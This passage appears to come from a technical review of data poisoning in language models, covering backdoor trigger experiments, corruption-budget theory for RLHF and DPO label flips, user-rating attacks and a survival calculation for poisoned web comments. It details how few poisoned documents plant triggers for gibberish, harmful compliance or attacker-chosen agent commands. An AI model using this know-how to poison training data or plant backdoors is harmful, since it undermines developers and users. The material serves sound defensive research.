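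The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can be tested only after the model has learned to refuse harmful requests.

To measure success, they had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. If every token were a random choice among 100 equally likely ones, the perplexity would be 100. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down.

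With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100, the attack failed at every size. The table gives approximate figures for 250 documents on the standard amount of data. The increases come from Anthropic's description of the result curves. Anthropic, an AI company, ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

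| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Increase in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model had the smallest increase, even though its share of poison was more than 20 times that of the largest. If the share decided the outcome, the smallest model should have had the largest increase. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

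The backdoor also appeared quite suddenly. In the two largest models, perplexity after the trigger began to climb once the model had seen about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The runs with only 100 poisoned documents therefore ended just before this point, which suggests a threshold rather than an effect that grows steadily from the first document.

In the main comparison, larger models were trained on more clean data, so two opposite effects could have cancelled out. More clean data might dilute the poison, while a larger model might learn more from each poisoned document. The runs on half and double the standard amount of clean data help separate these effects because they keep the model size fixed. In these runs, the backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, but the clean data varied only fourfold.

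The group tested a second behaviour on Pythia, a published model with 6.9 billion parameters whose training they could resume from a copy saved midway. The trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen.

### A hundredfold range in fine-tuning

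Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to test a wider range of dataset sizes. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger, using between 1,000 and 100,000 examples in total. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

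Tan, Huang and Li (2025), a separate group at the company hydrox.ai, found a similar threshold. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, they report that their fine-tuning backdoor became reliable at about 50 poisoned examples, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. These ranges are narrower, but the result comes from a different backdoor.

The required count is not exactly constant. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, Souly and colleagues fitted the success rate with the formula

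success = (2/n)^(0.9^b),

where n is the number of examples in the set and b the number of poisoned ones. To keep success at 80% while n grows from 1,000 to 100,000, b has to rise by about 17%. In general, the formula makes the required count grow with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. The researchers warn that slightly different data could have produced another equation, so it would be unwise to extrapolate from this one to much larger sets.

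Training settings can matter more than a hundredfold change in the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far the model moves at each update. In sets of 1,000 examples, reducing it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An estimate such as "250 documents" is therefore specific to the training procedure as well as the behaviour.

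### What later clean training did

The success rates above were all measured soon after the models trained on the poison. When Souly and colleagues continued training the Pythia models on only clean text, the German backdoor faded slowly. Three models that had all reached nearly 100% success lost the backdoor at different speeds, depending on how the poison had been mixed in, so success at the end of poisoning does not predict how long a backdoor will last. In the fine-tuning experiments, putting all the poison first and then training on 100,000 clean examples reduced success to almost zero.

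The group also tested a stand-in for safety training. German answers represented harmful ones, so the group trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples brought the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, and similar training removed the backdoor from Pythia almost entirely. But this training directly opposed the planted behaviour, so the results are weaker evidence of how safety training would affect a backdoor that a developer's examples happen not to cover. The 72 pretrained models did not go through realistic safety training.

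### Harder behaviours need more poison

Making a model produce gibberish is an easy goal for an attacker, and Anthropic left open whether the result would hold for more harmful behaviours or larger models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful behaviour, with a backdoor meant to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each and poisoned up to 0.1% of the text. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that operates a computer by typing commands.

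The agent had 32 attempts at each prompt, and a prompt counted as a success if the agent produced the command at least once. With 0.1% poison and a trigger that users' own requests might contain, the final success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a rare string that the attacker would have to insert, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command.

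When the group cut the poison to 0.0005% of the text, or 2,500 documents, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model, compared with 20% in a matching run at 0.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison as the 2,500-document run gave only 0.8%, so the low rates are too noisy to rank. They do show that a harder attack can fail almost every time even with ten times as many documents as the gibberish attack needed.

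These experiments cannot be used to tell whether a count or a percentage is the better measure, because the dataset was always the same size, so the count and the percentage always fell together. With identical amounts of poison and clean text, the larger models were more vulnerable, so the growth in model size may well have offset some of the dilution of the poison in the 2025 experiments.

The content of the poison mattered as much as its quantity. Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents. With the ordinary trigger in the largest model, one had a success rate of 92.7% and the other 3.2%. Counting the documents does not capture this difference.

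Some attacks try to shift a model's opinions without any trigger, and their effect seems to grow gradually with the amount of poison. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how often a model preferred the item that the poison favoured. For a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.001% of tokens raised the preference by 3.0 percentage points, 0.01% raised it by 9.5 and 0.1% by 18.6. These figures have no obvious threshold, and measuring the poison as a percentage fits them reasonably well.

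Fine-tuning weakened this effect more in larger models. The smallest kept about 40% of the shift at the highest poisoning rate, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. In the agent experiments, however, the attack succeeded most often on the largest models after fine-tuning. This may be because ordinary fine-tuning examples involve general opinions and can correct them, but don't involve responses to a trigger. The two groups also used different models and training methods, and nobody has tested both attacks in the same pipeline.

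### When clean data strengthens the poison

If the number of poisoned examples an attack needs is constant, this implies that the amount of clean data makes little difference. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data made a fixed amount of poison much more effective.

Researchers told a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy, fine-tuned only on these poisoned lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users, a copy trained on the mixture answered in German to 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number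 of steps did not produce this effect.

The explanation they propose is that the poison alone is ambiguous. The name and the number task always appear together, so training can link German to either, and it favours the task. Clean lists show the task without the name or any trace of German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In a simple regression model of this process, the share of the trait that the trigger brings out is

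L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, and a and c are constants that describe how strongly training resists each explanation. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean ones. With only 250 poisoned examples, L cannot exceed 14% however much clean data is added. The number of poisoned examples sets the ceiling, and the clean data determine how close the model comes to it.

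The experiments roughly followed this pattern. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the behaviour. In a training set fixed at 30,000, success peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were. Replacing the clean lists with general instruction data produced no German, as the model predicts for q near 0.

The effect occurs in image recognition as well as with hidden traits in text. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using 500 poisoned images with a white patch and the wrong label. On kinds of digit that had never been poisoned, the patch caused the intended mistake 9.8% of the time. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%.

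They have not tested pretraining or the full fine-tuning of large models. Clean data can also weaken poison. They cite an earlier experiment on hidden traits in which replacing a quarter of the data with clean examples almost eliminated the effect. Still, their results are a problem for anyone who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone, because the batch may look harmless until it is combined with the rest of the dataset.

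### Why theorems about average error still hold

A successful attack with 0.00016% of the data may seem to contradict theorems in which the damage shrinks along with the contamination fraction. Those theorems limit the average error on inputs from the clean distribution, which is

p · (error on inputs with the trigger) + (1 − p) · (error on all other inputs),

where p is the probability that a clean input contains the trigger. If p is one in a million, a model that fails every time it sees the trigger adds at most 0.0001% to the average error. By comparison, the lower bound for nasty noise allows an adversary that corrupts 0.00016% of labelled examples to force an error of 0.00032%. The backdoor does less average damage than this. But an attacker who can insert the trigger at will does not depend on p, and for inputs of the attacker's choosing the error can be close to 100%. This is the gap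 between average and targeted error that the nearest-neighbour example illustrated earlier.

Measurements of clean behaviour are consistent with this account. Souly and colleagues ran a poisoned Pythia model on eight standard tests, and every score was within one percentage point of the clean model's. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents were just as hard to spot from their test scores. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests with poison and 58.3% without it.

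The average also explains why extra clean data may not help. A model learns about a trigger mainly from the training documents that contain it. If no clean document contains it, poisoned documents make up 100% of the evidence about the trigger, whether the dataset has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. The lethal dose conjecture of Wang, Levine and Feizi leads to the same conclusion. It implies that if m clean documents contain the trigger, no defence can tolerate more than about m poisoned ones, so adding clean text without the trigger does not raise this limit.

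This reasoning explains how a small fixed number could be enough, but not why 250 documents worked and 100 did not. It also suggests that a trigger common in clean text should need more poison as the dataset grows. Tan and colleagues found that an everyday word worked about as well as a rare one, but in their data the word came at the end of a harmful request. That combination would still have been rare in the clean examples, so the finding does not count against this prediction.

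#### Average quality as a function of the fraction

For a claim about a model's general quality, the poisoned fraction remains the natural unit. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much randomly corrupted pretraining data raised perplexity on clean text. They used larger fractions than backdoor researchers do and did not measure backdoors at all. The relative increase roughly followed a power law,

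Δ ≈ C · ε^a,

where ε is the poisoned fraction. Here C is a fitted coefficient, not a total corruption. Both C and the exponent a changed during training and were higher for larger models, so even this relationship has no universal constants.

The exponent a measures how quickly the damage disappears as poison becomes rarer. If a = 2, a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that a = 2 is the usual case when the training loss varies smoothly and the clean model sits at a proper minimum. A small amount of poison then shifts the parameters by a distance proportional to ε. Since the clean loss is flat at its minimum, the shift raises it only in proportion to ε². But they measured fractional exponents, which smooth losses cannot produce. They suggest that rare but informative examples are responsible, and show in a solvable regression problem that such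 examples can lead to fractional exponents. The link from that problem to real language models is still a hypothesis.

### A budget curve for trigger strength

Backdoor attackers can vary the trigger as well as the amount of poison. A budget curve gives, for each poison fraction, the weakest trigger that reaches a chosen success rate. Seddik and Seddik (2026) derive such a curve in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* for a model simple enough to solve exactly.

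The clean data form two classes, each a normally distributed cloud of points, with centres on opposite sides of the origin. The attacker takes a fraction π of the points in one class, shifts each by a distance α in a fixed direction, and gives it the other class's label. At test time, the same shift serves as the trigger. The learner is a single neuron,

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

which predicts a class from the sign of f(x). Least squares determines w, β and c. If β is fixed at zero, the neuron is a linear classifier that cannot learn new features. In the feature-learning version, β is free and u points in the direction that detects the trigger best. The authors set u to this ideal direction to keep the mathematics exact. When they let gradient descent find u, it reached between 60% and 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger.

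In the linear classifier, the poisoned points tilt the weights by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered input then lies a distance α along that tilt, so the trigger changes f by an amount proportional to πα². In the feature-learning version, the poison creates a curvature β proportional to πα², and the neuron squares the trigger's size, which gives an effect proportional to πα⁴. To keep the success rate constant as π falls, the attacker must keep the relevant product constant:

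α ∝ π^(−1/2) with fixed features,

α ∝ π^(−1/4) with learned features.

Cutting the poison fraction a hundredfold therefore requires a trigger 10 times stronger if the features are fixed, but only about 3.2 times stronger if they are learned. The table uses the paper's formulas for small poison fractions. It assumes two classes that a clean model separates with 93% accuracy and a target success rate of 90%. Trigger strength is in standard deviations of the data.

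| Poisoned share of one class | Trigger needed, fixed features | Trigger needed, learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |
| 0.0001% | 2,507 | 60 |

Someone who uses a linear model to estimate what an attacker needs would look for far more conspicuous triggers than a real attacker has to use. In both versions, the poison changes clean accuracy only in proportion to π², so a test on ordinary inputs would reveal very little. Learning features lets the attacker reach the same maximum success rate, about 98.5% in this example, with a weaker trigger.

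The experiments used a synthetic dataset and three image tasks: telling handwritten threes from eights, pullovers from coats, and ships from birds. The slopes were close to −1/2 and −1/4. For threes and eights, with 1% poison and a trigger of strength 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with learned features and 15% with fixed ones. Seddik and Seddik drew the training points in these tests from normal distributions with the same averages and covariances as the images, so the tests check the formulas on realistic statistics but don't show that real images follow the same law. In a separate comparison on the four datasets, a weaker trigger was also enough to attack a neural network when its features could change during training.

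#### Why the curve does not explain a constant count

Seddik and Seddik present their result as a possible mechanism for the constant count in language models. Their curve makes small poisoned fractions less of an obstacle, but the trigger must also get stronger as the fraction falls. In the 2025 study by Souly's group, the poisoned fraction fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest. On the curve for learned features, the trigger would need to be 2.2 times stronger to compensate. Souly's group used the same trigger at every size, and it worked at least as well in the largest model as in the smallest.

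The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it can express the amount of poison only as a fraction, not as a count. It gives the same result for a hundred poisoned points in a million as for a hundred thousand in a billion. To explain the experiments, a theory would have to describe training on a finite dataset and allow the model to grow. Larger models might respond to the same string as though it were a stronger trigger, which would bring the curve closer to the experimental results, but nobody has measured the strength of a text trigger in comparable units.

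Whether a stronger trigger helps the attacker depends on how the attack is modeled. In the budget curve, the trigger has the same strength in training and at test time. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) treats the two strengths separately, because an attacker can edit training images freely, but a sticker on a road sign has a limited size. A very strong trigger in training makes the poisoned examples easy to classify, which may reduce their influence on the trained model.

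### Choosing the unit

A budget for language-model poisoning should use the unit that matches the claim it supports.

| Claim | Most suitable unit |
|---|---|
| How many separate items an attacker must get into the data | Documents or examples |
| How much text an attacker must supply | Tokens |
| How far general quality falls | Percentage of tokens |
| Whether a model has had enough exposure to learn a backdoor | Training steps that include poison |
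| How concentrated the poison is when the model sees it | Share of a batch |

How two attacks compare in size depends on whether they are measured in documents or tokens. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiments contained about 420,000 tokens. The 2,500 documents in the smallest agent experiment averaged only 200 tokens each, for a total of about 500,000. The agent experiment therefore used ten times as many documents but only about a fifth more tokens. Anthropic notes that an attacker who can get one web page into the training data can make the page longer, so limiting the number of documents does little to restrict an attacker unless document length is also limited.

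Training steps matter because a model updates its parameters once per batch, rather than after each document. In the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues found that attacks needed more poisoned samples when each batch contained more poison. When they filled whole batches with poison, the attack needed about four batches to reach a high success rate, which is roughly 4,100 sequences but only four updates. They suspect that a backdoor requires a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, though they did not test this separately. If so, a fixed number of poisoned samples is more effective when spread across more batches.

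Poisoned examples may eventually become too sparse to work. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, adding clean data began to weaken the backdoor once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. That cannot be a general limit, because the gibberish backdoor worked at far lower densities. If the 13-billion-parameter model had used batches of about two million tokens, as Pythia did, training would have taken about 124,000 steps, and the 250 poisoned documents would have appeared in only about 0.2% of them.

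## Corrupted preference labels and user feedback

Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of the models' answers. Typically, an annotator reads a prompt with two candidate responses and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict these choices. It assumes that the annotator prefers response y to response z with probability

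σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

and r is the reward the model assigns to each response. A response whose reward is 1 higher therefore wins about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to write responses with a high reward while staying close to its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the language model to the choices directly.

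Preference labeling is the closest practical match to the corruption budgets that theorists define over episodes. The model generates a whole response, token by token, and a person then gives it a single label. A corrupted label can only be the opposite of the honest one, so every corruption has the same size, and the number of corrupted episodes equals the total change. The transitions stay clean because the developer's computers generate the text. Many labels come from contractors or the public, who are obvious potential attackers.

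The match holds only where people's judgements enter the training data. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes group relative policy optimisation as a method that scores several responses to each prompt with a fixed rule, such as whether a sum is correct. It points out that this process uses no outside preference labels, so an attacker has none to flip.

### At most C flips in every run

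Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, define a label-flip budget for a learner that collects feedback as it goes. In each of K episodes, the learner follows a policy, and a person compares the resulting trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory. The honest label L_k is 1 if the person prefers the new trajectory and 0 otherwise. The adversary sees L_k and then chooses c_k, which is 1 for a flip and 0 for no flip. The learner receives

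O_k = L_k ⊕ c_k, with Σ_k c_k ≤ C in every run,

where ⊕ means that the label changes when c_k is 1. The learner knows C in advance. This is a strong adversary, and a dishonest annotator fits the description well, because annotators know their honest opinion before they decide whether to misreport it.

The learner tries to maximise the average reward in the worst share α of trajectories, a measure called conditional value-at-risk. With α = 0.1, only the worst tenth counts, and with α = 1 the measure is the ordinary average. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, its regret is of order

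(d/κ) · √(K/α) + dC/(κα),

leaving out logarithms and smaller terms. Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ is the smallest slope of σ over the reward differences that can occur. If those differences stay between −1 and 1, κ is about 0.2. Learning the transitions as well adds a further term, but that term does not contain C, because the adversary can change only labels.

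The corruption term grows in proportion to dC, as it does for linear bandits with a strong adversary. It also grows as α shrinks, because an error about a trajectory in the worst tail can be given up to 1/α times the weight. With 10 features, 100,000 episodes and 500 flips, the bound is about 41,000 for the ordinary average and 300,000 for the worst tenth. The second bound gives no information because no learner can lose more than 200,000 on this scale.

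Ni and Lai limit the effect of each flip by weighting comparisons by uncertainty, much as He and colleagues do for contextual bandits. In a small simulation with nine possible policies, 6,000 episodes, 20 flips and α = 0.2, the weighted learner's average regret was about 2,600 to 2,700 under four different attacks. A version that allowed for the same 20 flips but weighted all comparisons equally had regret of about 5,400 to 5,500. A third learner, which ignored corruption, sometimes had lower regret than the weighted one, so protecting against corruption could add more regret than the corruption itself. But with 80 flips, the third learner's range of plausible reward weights excluded the true weights at some point in every one of the ten trials.

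### Random mistakes and replaced records

Annotators also mislabel data by accident. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that each label flips independently with the same probability ε, which is below one half and known to the learner. Because nobody chooses which labels to flip, the learner can correct for the errors on average.

Suppose 70% of honest annotators prefer answer A, and 10% of labels flip at random. The recorded share is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. A learner that knows the flip rate can recover the true share as (0.66 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.2) = 70%. Robust DPO makes the corresponding correction in its training loss, which becomes

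[(1 − ε) · (loss on the recorded label) − ε · (loss on the opposite label)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on clean labels. For a policy described by d parameters and trained on n comparisons, Chowdhury and colleagues bound the estimation error by the order of

(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n).

Random flips therefore multiply the clean bound by 1.01 at a flip rate of 0.5%, by 1.25 at 10% and by 5 at 40%. The error still shrinks to zero in each case as data accumulate. Developers rarely know the flip rate, so the paper suggests choosing a value by cross-validation, which compares how well different values work on data held back from training.

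*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker that inspects all N comparisons and then alters up to εN of them, changing the label, the trajectories or both. The paper calls this Huber contamination, although an adversary that sees the data and picks its targets is closer to strong contamination. The model makes no assumption about why a record is wrong, so it covers both malicious annotators and honest ones whose errors follow an unusual pattern.

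Mandal and colleagues fit a reward model to the fraction 1 − ε of comparisons that best agree with it, then repeat the selection and the fit until neither improves much. They then look for a policy that does well even under pessimistic estimates of the reward. If the data cover every feature well, the remaining loss is nearly proportional to ε. Under weaker assumptions about coverage, the bound scales with √ε or ε^(1/4). At 0.5% corruption (ε = 0.005), these three terms are about 0.005, 0.07 and 0.27, before factors for episode length and the number of features. As with other fraction budgets, collecting more data at the same ε does not lower these bounds.

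### 500 flips in 100,000 comparisons

Suppose a company collects 100,000 comparisons and dishonest annotators flip 500 of them. The total corruption is C = 500 and the contamination fraction is ε = 0.5%. If the dataset grows to 10 million comparisons, a budget of C = 500 still allows only 500 flips, or 0.005% of the labels, while a budget of ε = 0.5% allows 50,000.

The table compares the guarantees, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first row is for 10 features and the ordinary average, with each comparison counted as one episode.

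| Assumption | Who flips labels | Effect at 100,000 comparisons | Effect at 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most C = 500 flips (Ni and Lai) | An adversary that sees each honest label | Adds 0.25 per episode to the regret bound | Adds 0.0025 per episode |
| Random flips at a rate of 0.5% (Chowdhury and colleagues) | Careless annotators with no aim | Raises the error bound by 1% | Still raises it by 1%, but the bound itself is ten times smaller |
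| Any 0.5% of records (Mandal and colleagues) | An adversary that has seen the whole dataset | Leaves a loss that depends on ε | Leaves the same loss |

A random flip rate of 0.5% produces 500 flips on average, so roughly half of all such datasets would exceed a limit of C = 500. Setting C to 600 would cover almost all of them.

#### When all the flips concern one topic

Concentrating all 500 flips on one topic leaves C and ε unchanged but can do much more damage. Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons on each of 100 topics, and honest annotators prefer a careful answer to a reckless one 80% of the time. If the attacker flips five votes for the careful answer on each topic, its share falls from 80% to 79.5%. If the attacker instead flips 500 of the 800 votes for the careful answer on one topic, its share there falls to 30%, and the model learns that people prefer the reckless answer 70% of the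 time.

The random-flip guarantee no longer applies because the flips are not random. Half of the labels within the topic are wrong, and random flips at that rate would remove all information.

Ni and Lai's guarantee still holds but gives the topic little protection. If each topic needs its own feature, d is 100 and the corruption term is 250,000, which exceeds the largest possible loss of 200,000. Even a much tighter bound on total regret would not protect a single topic, because a topic that comes up in 1% of 100,000 episodes can add at most 2,000 to the total.

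Mandal and colleagues' bound reflects the problem through its coverage term ξ. With a separate feature for each of the 100 topics, ξ can be at most about 1%. Their bound for well-covered data includes ε divided by ξ, which is at least 0.5 here before the other factors are applied. A developer who needs a particular topic to stay reliable should therefore state a budget for that topic, in this case 500 flips out of 1,000.

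### Choosing which labels to flip

Some labels influence the trained model more than others. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) study a malicious annotator who can set labels but cannot alter the prompts or responses. They ask how few labels the annotator would need to flip for the developer to end up with a reward model of the annotator's choosing.

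If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the labels affect it only through one total per feature. Many sets of flips produce the same totals, so the attacker can pick the smallest set. With a single feature, flipping the label of one pair whose responses differ by 1 in that feature has the same effect as flipping the labels of ten pairs whose responses differ by 0.1. This reduces the number of flips most when there are few features and many comparisons, which Kusaka and colleagues regard as usual in practice.

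They express the search as an optimisation problem that a standard solver can handle, and use it to reduce the number of flips in existing attacks. In the theory, the attacker can shift the probability of a label by any amount, whereas a real annotator can only flip the label or leave it, so a real attack may need slightly more flips than the calculated minimum. Still, testing a budget of 500 by flipping 500 random labels will underestimate what a deliberate attacker could do.

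#### Whether the number of flips must grow with the data

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove a lower bound on the number of label flips needed to attack DPO when a weighted sum of features determines how likely the policy is to give each response. Training moves the policy against the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and stops where the gradient is zero. Flipping a given label adds the same vector to the gradient whatever the current policy. The vector's length is at most 2β, where β is the DPO setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point.

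To make training stop at a target policy, the attacker has to cancel the gradient g that the clean data produce there. It therefore needs at least

|g| / (2β)

flips. The loss is a sum over all comparisons, so doubling a dataset without changing its composition roughly doubles g and the minimum number of flips. The paper also cites earlier work by Nika and colleagues, who found that an attacker who adds comparisons instead of flipping them needs a number proportional to the size of the dataset. Both results suggest that a percentage is the right unit, whereas the backdoor experiments on pretraining and fine-tuning favoured a count.

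The two findings are compatible if the attacker's goal is narrow. Suppose the target policy differs from the clean one on only one topic, and that topic has its own features. Comparisons on other topics have the same effect on training at both policies, so they contribute nothing to g. Adding honest comparisons on the attacked topic would raise the minimum, but adding even a million on other topics would not.

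#### Discarding the most influential comparisons

Flipping a label adds a vector to the gradient. The vector's length does not depend on which response won, so a defender can calculate it for every pair without knowing which labels are false. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) use this in a second paper, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, to rank the pairs by influence. If the attacker can flip at most C labels, the defender removes the C most influential pairs before training. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

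The proof bounds how far the gradient can move from its value on the full clean dataset. With β = 1, 100,000 comparisons and C = 500, discarding pairs may shift the gradient by up to 0.02, and the surviving flips may add another 0.01. But 500 flips can shift the gradient of ordinary DPO by at most 0.01, so the worst-case bound for the defence is three times the bound for ordinary DPO. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem does not rank methods.

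They therefore rely on experiments to show a benefit. They trained on 160,000 comparisons from the public Stanford Human Preferences collection and flipped 48,000 of them (30%), which they describe as a stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. When the flips hit the most influential pairs, removing those pairs reduced divergence from the cleanly trained policy, from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a chosen policy, divergence fell only from 0.130 to 0.118, with both methods also using a penalty that kept the policy close to its starting point.

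At smaller budgets, the defence could do more harm than the attack, because it discarded or discounted useful data. The guarantee also fails if the attacker flips more labels than the defender assumed. For 500 flips in 100,000 labels, these results give little reason to expect trimming to help, unless the flips are concentrated on influential pairs.

### Backdoors in comparison data

Most experiments have tested attackers who choose the prompts and responses as well as the labels. An early study, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), used poisoned feedback to plant a trigger word that unlocked harmful answers across subjects. *GREAT* (2025), a later paper on backdoors in RLHF, reports that this and several other early attacks poisoned 1% to 5% of the data. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, that would be 1,000 to 5,000, or two to ten times the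 500 flips in the example.

*PoisonBench* (2024) is a benchmark for attacks on preference data. It poisons only the preference data and leaves the data for the earlier instruction fine-tuning clean. Preference data is a real weak point because developers often get comparisons from annotators or other companies' models and cannot trace how each one was produced.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapts this procedure to two models and poisons 10% of the comparisons. The backdoor was meant to make a model express a negative view of AI, without being asked for one, when a prompt involved AI. The attack succeeded more often after the poisoned training, and both models still improved on a test of helpful and harmless behaviour. However, the models' learned preference for poisoned responses carried over only partly to what they wrote on new prompts. An auditor who checks only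 which of two answers a model prefers could therefore overestimate how often the backdoor will appear in use.

### Ratings from ordinary users

Companies also train models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who, like any ordinary user, can write prompts and rate responses but cannot write the responses. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then rates the false one highly whenever it appears. The false statement appeared often enough for this to work, in 43% of trials with GPT-5, 47% with Qwen2.5-7B and 68% with Zephyr-7B.

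In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 rated examples used to train Zephyr-7B were poisoned. One false claim was that an invented animal existed. In two-option questions that did not repeat the attacker's instructions, the model chose this claim 65% of the time, up from 5% before the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so routine testing would probably not have revealed the attack.

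Adding clean examples did little to weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings on unrelated subjects do not counteract the false claim, much as comparisons on other topics leave the gradient unchanged in the DPO calculation.

The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answer. With 1,000 to 5,000 examples, of which 10% to 40% were poisoned, the model did not repeat the false claims about the animal or the news. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. It was easier to train the model to write insecure code. With 200 poisoned examples, 60% of its programs left out a security check, perhaps because the model could already write such code and training only had to make it more likely.

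The results also depend on the training method. The figures above come from KTO, which uses single ratings. When the researchers switched to DPO with the same 200 poisoned examples, they reported an effect of 11% on two-option questions, relative to the original model, and 5% on open-ended ones. These effects are far smaller than the earlier ones, although the researchers describe them as comparable. The experiments used small open models and unfiltered ratings, so they do not show how a commercial system with its own safeguards would respond.

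A label-flip budget does not cover this attack, even if it counts every false rating. In Ni and Lai's model, the learner's policy and chance determine which trajectory is labeled, and the adversary can only change the label. A user who writes the prompt also chooses what the feedback is about, and can direct all of it at one claim. Mandal and colleagues' budget comes closer because it lets the adversary replace the whole record. Under that budget, the attack with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones has an ε of about 1%.

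## Estimating how much data a real attacker can corrupt

A theorem takes its corruption budget as given, and many experimenters simply choose one. Someone responsible for a real system has to estimate the budget from what outsiders can actually do. The work starts with a list of the places where their data enter the training set, such as public web pages, encyclopedias that anyone can edit, files on other people's servers, users' phones, and ratings or preference labels. For each of these,

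poisoned items in training = items placed × share collected × share that survives filtering and deduplication.

The model's exposure to the poison is the result multiplied by the number of times training repeats each item. The attacker's cost per poisoned item is total spending divided by the number of poisoned items.

### From a comment box to a training set

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* makes this calculation for comments on web pages. Graf and colleagues sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text used in pretraining. They replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages, then ran the copies through the software that prepared Dolma 3, an open training dataset. The table applies the rates they measured to a million pages.

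| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes a quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

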